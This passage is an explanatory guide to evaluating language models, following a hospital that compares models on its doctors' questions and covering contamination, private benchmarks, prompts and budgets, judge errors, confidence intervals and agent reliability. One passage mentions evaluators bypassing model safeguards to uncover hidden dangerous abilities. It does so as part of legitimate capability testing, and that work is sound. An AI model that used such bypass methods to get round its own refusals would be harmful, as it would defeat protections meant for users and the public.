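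This could be a sign of memorisation, but a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The researchers conclude that familiarity adds only a little to the scores, because accuracy held up on the large majority of questions that models couldn't reconstruct. This evidence is limited because a model might fail to recall a question from its options and still remember the answer once it sees the question.

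None of these probes measures contamination directly. The researchers wrote in November 2026 that direct measurement is generally impossible for closed models, because their developers don't disclose the training data. Models with published weights have the same problem unless the developer also publishes the data. The hospital can ask the vendor whether anyone has searched the training data for MedQA's questions, but it couldn't check the answer.

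### Public and private benchmarks

Keeping a benchmark private reduces contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking the benchmark. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is the definition of the construct and the evidence that the test measures it.

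Their template is the SAT, the US college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The argument for secrecy comes from economics. A developer that doesn't know exactly how it will be tested has more reason to improve its model generally, because it can't prepare for that test alone.

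The argument for a public benchmark is that a private one requires trusting whoever runs it. Scale AI, for instance, runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to developers, which could give its clients an advantage. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on it.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing views. Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark favours insiders, and that the answer to contamination is to keep adding new items. Supporters of full secrecy think reproducibility matters less than keeping models from memorising the test.

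The proposal would also make it harder for outsiders to find faults in a benchmark. Nananukul and Kejriwal could find suspect answer keys only because the questions and keys were public. If a private benchmark had the same faults, outsiders would see only the scores. Publishing items once new ones have replaced them would let outsiders at least audit the old set. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend something close to this for medicine: a hidden set of questions, new ones on a fixed schedule, and separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training ended.

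Private questions can leak too. To test a model through a company's online service, the evaluator has to send the company the questions, and the company may store them. One way to avoid this is to run the model on the evaluator's own computers. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way, using images that developers never see.

NIST (2026) is extending the approach with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July. Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

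The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST has set no dates for its later phases. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, all image analysis, which come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, so the hospital would learn little from a good score about how well a model would answer its doctors' questions.

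The hospital might eventually submit its own questions to AITE and learn how leading models handle them without publishing anything, but NIST will accept very few datasets at first and will choose them partly for how easy they are to add. In the meantime, the hospital can get much of the same protection by keeping its 200 questions off the web and running the candidate models on its own computers.

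## Setting the test conditions and grading the answers

The hospital now has 200 questions from its own doctors and a few models that run on its own computers. It still has to write an evaluation protocol, and the choices it makes there can change a model's score by more than the difference in score between two good models.

### Three aims that conflict

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes its three aims for a protocol from NIST's draft. Comparability means that a difference between two scores comes from the models, not from how the evaluator tested them. External validity, at this stage, means that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. Cost control means weighing thoroughness against computing power and staff time.

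A hospital comparing language models for its doctors has to trade off ease of testing, comparable scores and realistic conditions. Sending every model the same bare question would take little work and make the scores easy to compare. However, the doctors would use the model inside the hospital's software, with a search tool and a page of instructions. Testing the models that way would show more about how they perform in daily use, but someone would have to build the software first, and instructions written for one model may make another perform worse. Adapting the instructions to each model would fix that but multiply the work.

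The Network's solution is to treat the grading of answers separately from their generation. Grading should always be the same for all models. If a strict grader marked one model and a lenient grader another, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the graders. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is each model's best performance, because it is hard to tell what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. The hospital will adopt one model and can write instructions for it, so it has good reason to let the prompts differ. If its software came with fixed instructions, it should use those for every model.

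"The same settings" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI gives every model an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question) and uses each model's default temperature, so temperatures may differ between models even though the rule is the same.

Developers often change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI cut the number of attempts in its majority vote on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, from 64 to 8 between its o1 and o3 models. The paper also says that only the figures for two older Claude models are comparable in a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

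Common grading is an established practice because it takes almost no effort and the case for it is hard to dispute. Matching the rest of the protocol to the evaluation's objective is established only as a principle. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the Network agree an evaluation may aim at best-case performance or at expected real-world use, but have not settled what evaluators should prioritise when they adapt prompts and settings.

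### Prompts, sampling and reasoning effort

The format of a prompt used to have a large effect on scores. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several small models the same science questions in two common formats. Changing the format raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

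Newer models are less sensitive to the prompt and temperature, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes an experiment with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. Chance could explain that range on so few questions, and repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

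Evaluators have not settled on a standard temperature either. The defaults for GPQA Diamond in four popular evaluation libraries range from 0 to 1. Stating and justifying the chosen temperature is easy enough to count as established practice.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort generally improves scores and costs more, and the Network notes that the effect can be especially large in advanced mathematics. The setting an evaluator chooses may not reach the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through an intermediary, the setting was lost on the way, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who tested only one level would probably not have noticed.

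### Token and time budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the item, even if it was close to a solution. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much token limits matter. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Published evaluations typically allow about 16,000 tokens on one of these benchmarks and a million on another.

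The researchers removed two other obstacles. When the record of an agent's work grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other half it reported whether the answer was correct.

Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. But on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, so the hospital probably needn't pay for very long attempts.

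In cybersecurity, the token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

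These figures need some care, because the cybersecurity tests told agents whether they had succeeded. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but it would be unrealistic for a clinical question, where the doctor asking doesn't already know the answer. An evaluator who adopts the large budgets should decide separately whether to include the feedback.

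McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve across budgets and comparing model generations at matched budgets. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. This practice is still emerging, and many evaluators report a score at one modest budget, partly because large budgets are expensive. AISI is still working out how to find the smallest informative budget and how to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs.

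### Tools, scaffolds and hardware

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A simple standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure what the best systems can do, though this makes the results somewhat harder to reproduce. An evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model can also overfit it to the benchmark.

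The computer an agent works on can affect its score. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in six setups with different memory and processing limits, including one with no limit. The strictest setup killed any process that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setup.

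The extra resources helped in two ways. Up to about three times the recommended amount, they mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents could use methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages and ran out of memory under the strict limit, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical agents to those that make good use of extra resources.

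Anthropic advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points on coding-agent leaderboards until the setups are known to match. That threshold is a rough guide based mainly on one benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Controlling hardware limits and designing scaffolds are both emerging practices, and the Network leaves scaffold design to other guidance.

### Providers and degraded models

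The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on which company serves it. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found differences for every model. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Problems were worse with a recently released model than with an established one. Unlike in its usual evaluations, Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers in this experiment, so an evaluator who reruns failed requests should see smaller differences.

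The API used to access a model can affect its score as much as the choice of provider. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one that most evaluators use.

The hospital plans to run its models itself, which the Network considers a particular risk. Its engineers might compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware (quantisation), or format conversations differently from the model's training data. Either can make a model worse without producing an error message.

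To catch such faults, the Network advises comparing results on the small exploratory set with scores published by the developer or others. But it also suggests that this set contain perhaps two to five items. With five items, evaluators might notice that a model produces gibberish, but they couldn't detect a drop from 80% to 70%. A better check would be to run the model on a public benchmark with a known score. GPQA is a reasonable choice, because Epoch AI found that its own GPQA scores closely match those most developers report. Checking for degraded serving is easy to justify, but the practice is still emerging because evaluators don't have an agreed test for it.

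### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses to answer can get the same score as a model that doesn't know. The hospital should leave the model's safeguards on, because its doctors will use the model with them, and a refusal to discuss an overdose would be a real failure. A government institute testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs them off, because refusals may hide an ability that an attacker could unlock. It can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, or try to bypass them.

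The Network asks evaluators to document which test conditions they chose, why, and any methods they used to get around refusals. Documenting the choice is simple enough to be routine, but how to remove the effect of safeguards is less settled, since a failed attempt to bypass them doesn't show that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### Eliciting a model's abilities

Elicitation techniques include asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, and generating several answers and picking the best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved models about as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

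The work is a series of experiments, so the evaluator needs to separate the items used for experimenting from the items that produce the final score. The Network suggests three sets with no items in common: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run the model with ordinary settings on the exploratory items and read everything it writes. This shows obvious problems, such as answers in the wrong format.
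2. Run the same settings on the tuning set to get a baseline.
3. Find the most common causes of failure, change the prompt, tools or settings to address them, and run the tuning set again. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that didn't help.
4. Stop when further changes bring little improvement, and fix the protocol.
5. Run the final set and report that score.

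METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. The evaluator may repair a crashed server and run the item again, but a failure stands if the model misunderstood the task, even if a better prompt would obviously have prevented it.

This strictness is needed because tuning on the reported items rewards luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings of a prompt on 50 items, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each item right with any of them. The expected score is 30 out of 50, but some wordings will do better by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 36, or 72%. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by about 12 points, even though nobody cheated. On 50 fresh items, the winning wording would average 60%.

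The same thing happens if an evaluator sees a disappointing final score, adjusts the prompt and runs the final set again, because that set is then a tuning set. A comparison can also be skewed if one model gets 20 rounds of tuning and the other gets two.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, because what matters is the number of items in each set. With 10,000 items, a few hundred might be plenty for tuning, so reserving 7,000 would waste most of them. The hospital has only 200 questions. If it kept 50 for the final score and a model got 85% of them right, the margin of uncertainty would be about 10 points either way. Keeping 150 and tuning on about 46 would reduce the margin to about 6 points. That seems the better choice, since the hospital is choosing between models and doesn't need the best possible prompt for each.

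Some agent benchmarks are too small to split. The FrontierMath set in McFadyen and colleagues' study had 12 tasks, so a quarter of it is only three. An evaluator with so few tasks could tune on similar tasks from elsewhere or use a standard protocol without tuning.

Keeping tuning data separate is an established safeguard in machine learning, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists it among the suggested remedies for problems with test data. Yet the Network calls neglecting it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The rest of elicitation is less settled, and AISI describes it as part science and part craft, treating its more intuitive elements as evolving norms.

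### Exact match, unit tests and rubrics

A grader has to recognise a right answer however the model words it. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models, and point out that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models themselves. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that simple code can check them, have a model grade them, or pay people to grade them.

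Exact match, the method used to grade the boiling-point question, is the simplest kind of restriction. It takes little compute and always gives the same mark to the same answer. Because it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, the evaluator should read a sample of the answers it marked wrong. For short answers that can take many forms, some evaluators use a language model only to judge whether the answer and the key are equivalent. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, uses this method for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

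Unit tests are short programs that check whether code behaves correctly. They allow for the many ways to write a correct program, but only if they test what the task asked for. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected working code. It also found that models were more likely to pass if they had seen the problems in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the task descriptions left out. To find this kind of fault, an evaluator would need to run the tests on a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the official one. The official solution would pass despite the fault, because the tests were written around it.

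Exact match and unit tests are established methods, and their typical faults are well known. Rubrics are also common, but the rules for turning them into scores vary. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The model would score 95% on average with partial credit, but about 60% if an answer counts only when it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis applies this all-or-nothing rule to GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long documents. For FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, it combines tests with a rubric and gives zero to any answer that fails a "blocking" check.

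The hospital might want something similar. An answer that gets nine points right and gives a fatal dose shouldn't earn 90%.

### How a judge's errors change a score

The hospital's questions have open-ended answers, so it might use an LLM judge with a rubric. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then gets 47.5 points for its right answers and 5 points for wrong answers the judge accepts, so it scores 52.5%. A model that is right 80% of the time gets 76 points plus 2, so it scores 78%. The measured gap between the two models is 25.5 points, while the true gap is 30.

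*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship. For this judge it is:

observed score = 0.95 × true score + 0.10 × (1 − true score)

This simplifies to 0.85 × true score + 0.10, so every measured gap between models is 85% of its real size. Measured scores are too high when the true score is below about 67% and too low when it is above that.

If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the ranking is still correct on average. But a judge may be more lenient with some models than with others. Suppose a third model is right 78% of the time and writes such plausible wrong answers that the judge rejects only 80% of them. Its score would be 78.5%, slightly above that of the model that is right 80% of the time. Using the same judge for every model is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

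This is why the Network wants evaluators to check a judge against human marks. The sample should include answers from every model and enough wrong answers to estimate how often the judge rejects them. If people mark 200 answers and only 40 are wrong, an estimate that the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The Network also suggests using several judges or rubrics and measuring how well they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than a check against people, because two judges can make the same mistake. Although the principle of checking judges is established, the details are still unsettled.

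### Correcting the score

An evaluator that knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the example judge, the evaluator subtracts 0.10 from the observed score and divides the result by 0.85, which turns 52.5% back into 50% and 78% back into 80%.

The correction magnifies errors when the judge is inaccurate. If a judge accepted 60% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones, the evaluator would have to divide by 0.20, so a 1-point error in the observed score would become a 5-point error in the corrected one.

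Prediction-powered inference, which the Network mentions as an option, corrects the judge's score more directly. The judge marks all the answers and people mark a random sample of them. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average mark on that sample from the people's average mark, and adds the difference to the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge accepts 780 of 1,000 answers, or 78%. In a sample of 200, people accept 160 and the judge accepts 156. The judge's score on the sample is 2 percentage points too low, so the corrected overall score is 80%.

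The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and report the 80% that people found in their sample, but the margin of uncertainty would then be about 5.5 points, compared with about 3.9 when the judge's marks on the other 800 answers are included. Without the judge, people would have to mark about 400 answers to get the same 3.9-point margin. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's marks get, so a nearly useless judge has little influence on the result.

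*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out a practical difference between the two corrections. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can in principle estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates for all of them. The model with plausible wrong answers would break that assumption. Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption but needs new human marks for every model. Both corrections are mathematically sound, but they are emerging practices in AI evaluation. Researchers are still comparing them, and the Network only suggests that evaluators consider one of them.

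The hospital may not need either. If it has three models left and keeps 150 questions for the final score, its doctors would have to mark 450 answers, which would take 15 hours at two minutes each. An LLM judge would be more useful during tuning, when somebody has to mark the same questions again after every change to the prompt.

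## How certain a score is

Each of the hospital's models now has a score on the 150 final questions. A gap between two models' scores might disappear if the models answered 150 other questions, or answered the same ones again.

### Two questions behind one percentage

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all items of the same kind. The best estimate of both is often the same percentage, but the error bars differ.

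The error bar for benchmark accuracy covers only the variation in a model's answers between attempts, because the items are fixed. The error bar for generalized accuracy also covers the variation that comes from using a sample of items. The NIST AI 800-2 draft names the same two sources of variation, according to Princeton University's comment.

A company that checks every software update against the same 500 test cases probably wants benchmark accuracy, but a hospital wants generalized accuracy because its doctors will ask new questions.

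### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. If every item is marked right or wrong, with one attempt each, the formula is:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items)

If a model gets 87% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of its score is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 198), or about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 4.7 points, so it runs from 82.3% to 91.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST AI 800-2 draft also calls for standard errors or confidence intervals.

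This interval is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Suppose the model always gets 160 of the 198 questions right, always gets 14 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 24 right. Only those 24 questions can change its score from one run to the next.

| Attempts per question | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
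|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 points |

By making more attempts at each question, an evaluator can soon measure the model's accuracy on these 198 questions almost exactly, but learns little about its accuracy on other questions. An evaluator who made ten attempts at each question and entered all 1,980 answers into the formula separately would get a standard error of 0.8 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. The correct method is to average the attempts at each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages.

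Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a more stable score, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In one example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to 100% across the questions. Its average score is 67%. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75%. This score is more repeatable, but it no longer describes the model at its usual temperature.

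The formula also fails when a benchmark has few items and the score is near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20, yet a model with a true accuracy of 87% would get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

The interval does not cover every kind of error. GPQA's questions are not a random sample of all difficult science questions, so the assumption that they represent "items of the same kind" is only partly true. If the hospital collected all its questions in the emergency department, it could learn little from the interval about scores on questions from the cancer ward. The interval also leaves out grading errors, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items cannot remove a judge's bias towards one system.

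### Items that come in groups

The basic formula assumes that each item provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

Statisticians handle this with a clustered standard error. It adds a term for every pair of items in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (score of item i − average) × (score of item j − average)

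Here n is the number of items, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items in a group have nothing in common, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller calculated both versions from real results for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

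The hospital may have the same problem without noticing it. If ten of its questions are about one patient, they shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This wastes information when both models answered the same items, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores but changes the gap between them much less.

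A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. The evaluator can also get it from the separate standard errors and the correlation between the models' item scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and model A gets 870 right while model B gets 840, a 3-point lead for A. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval for that lead of −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero. But suppose the item-level results show that both models were right on 790 questions, only A was right on 80, and only B was right on 50. The correlation between the models' results is then about 0.48, and the interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 5.2 points. Without running more tests, the evaluator can now be fairly confident that A is better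 on questions like these.

Pairing and clustering can change the overall conclusion too. In an example with invented scores, Miller compares two models on three benchmarks. "Dreadnought" leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, while "Galleon" leads by 2.5 on MATH. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, because MATH has 5,000 questions. The intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, because HumanEval has only 164 questions and MGSM consists of translations of the same 250.

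Paired comparison is a standard statistical method, but it can't be done from two published totals alone. An evaluator who has both sets of item-level results has little reason not to use it, because it requires no further data.

### How many items a comparison needs

Before running anything, an evaluator can work out whether a test is large enough to detect the difference that matters. This is power analysis, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends when choosing a benchmark, without explaining how to do it. Under the usual convention, the test should detect a real difference 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. The number of items needed is then roughly:

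items = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one item ÷ (smallest difference that matters)²

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many questions. Assuming a plausible variance of one ninth, Miller finds that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

When the number of items is fixed, more attempts per item make a score more precise. For a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that the smallest reliably detectable gap between two models falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten. The calculation assumes a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Leading models now get most GPQA questions right, so their scores vary less and the detectable gap is probably smaller.

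If the hospital's models disagree about as often as A and B did, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more with its 150 questions. It would need about 1,100 questions to detect a 3-point gap. The hospital could decide that a smaller gap doesn't matter to its doctors and choose between similar models on price or speed.

### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

The methods so far treat a benchmark as a list of scores to average. Keller and colleagues instead use generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which estimate how hard each item is and how able each language model is. In a simple version, the analysis goes like this:

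1. Record whether each language model got each item right on each attempt.
2. Give each language model an ability and each item a difficulty, and assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The formula is log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a right answer.
3. Assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and estimate how wide it is. Statisticians call the item terms "random effects" because they treat the items as draws from a larger population.
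4. Have software find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers.
5. To get a model's generalized accuracy, average its chance of success over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark happens to have.

For example, a language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 3. For a model with an ability of 1, the chances are 73% and 12%. Examiners have long used similar methods, known as item response theory, to score people, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies them to language models.

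Keller and colleagues tried GLMMs on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, the estimated accuracies on GPQA Diamond were similar whichever method the researchers used. For generalized accuracy, the intervals were widest with the simple average, narrower when repeated attempts were averaged and narrowest with the GLMM. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

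The method also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard a question was for the models.

In BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading small tables of data and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results on each question tended to be consistent across attempts, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On the argument task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. An evaluator who wanted more precise scores would gain more from adding questions to the first task and attempts to the second.

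The simple version of the method assumes that items hard for one language model are hard for all of them. Contamination would break that assumption, because a model that had memorised some of the hardest answers would do better on those items than on easier ones. The method needs an extra term when items come in groups, and a few broken questions may not fit the bell curve it assumes. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and an item that is unexpectedly hard or easy may turn out to have a wrong answer key.

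The simulations are important because the researchers know the right answer in them. With real data, nobody knows a model's true generalized accuracy, so a narrow interval doesn't prove that the method works. GLMMs are established in other fields but are an emerging practice in AI evaluation, where few evaluators use them. The UK's AI Security Institute has a related framework, HiBayES, for results with several layers, such as repeated attempts at items within topics.

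An evaluator with one benchmark and two models probably doesn't need a GLMM, since averaging the attempts and comparing the models item by item requires fewer assumptions. A GLMM is more useful when many models have answered the same items and the evaluator also wants to learn about the benchmark itself.

### What more tasks cannot fix

For agents, the scaffold adds another source of variation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models with a term for it to more than 30,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. They then asked how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks and scaffolds. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

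reliability of a ranking = M ÷ (M + T ÷ tasks + S ÷ scaffolds + E ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variance in ability between models. T measures how much better some models do on particular tasks, S measures how much better some do with particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks T and E, but S shrinks only if the evaluator also adds scaffolds.

When the researchers treated each model and its scaffold as one system, the benchmarks ranked the systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. When they asked which underlying model was better, reliability fell to between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.1. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore rely on these rankings more than a researcher comparing the models inside them. Most of the nine benchmarks from the main leaderboard used only two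 scaffolds, so the estimates of S are rough.

For a ranking across many kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

### One success in k tries, or k out of k

Two measures can expose the inconsistency that an average hides. Pass@k, as earlier, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

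pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table compares two agents, each of which has an average score of 70%.

| | Average | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first agent would be a poor choice for processing refunds unsupervised, because five customers with the same problem would all get the right result only 17% of the time.

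Evaluators have to calculate both measures for each task and then average each measure across tasks. Applying the formula for pass^5 to the overall score of 70% would give 17% for both agents, which is wrong for the second.

Repeated attempts also improve the estimate of generalized accuracy for the first agent but not the second. On 100 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is 4.6 points for both. With five attempts per task, it falls to 2.0 points for the first agent but stays at 4.6 for the second, which does the same thing every time on a given task.

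Asking three models all 150 of the hospital's final questions five times would give its doctors 2,250 answers to mark. Asking every question once and repeating only 30 of them, four more times each, would add 360 answers to the single run, or about 12 hours of marking at two minutes each. That would give a rough idea of whether a doctor who asks the same question twice gets the same quality of answer.

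### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind Princeton's comment to NIST. Its final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, up from 14. The researchers scored them on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Five attempts at each task |
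| Robustness | Faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with each disturbance, relative to ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's confidence in its own answer, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Rule-breaking, severity of harm | An LLM judge reading transcripts |

An agent is calibrated if, when it claims 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

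The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as web research, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better, but on GAIA the agents did not get better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

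The researchers measured the consistency of outcomes with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An earlier version had an error that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five, which should score 0.36. *New Paper*, a blog post about that version, reported scores from 30% to 75%. The researchers corrected the error after four readers pointed it out. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87, though it also includes newer models. With five attempts per task, agents still look somewhat too consistent. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

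The tracker's figures support the main finding, but that finding depends on how the researchers built the overall score. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is at least 0.84 for every agent, so it had little room to improve. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84.

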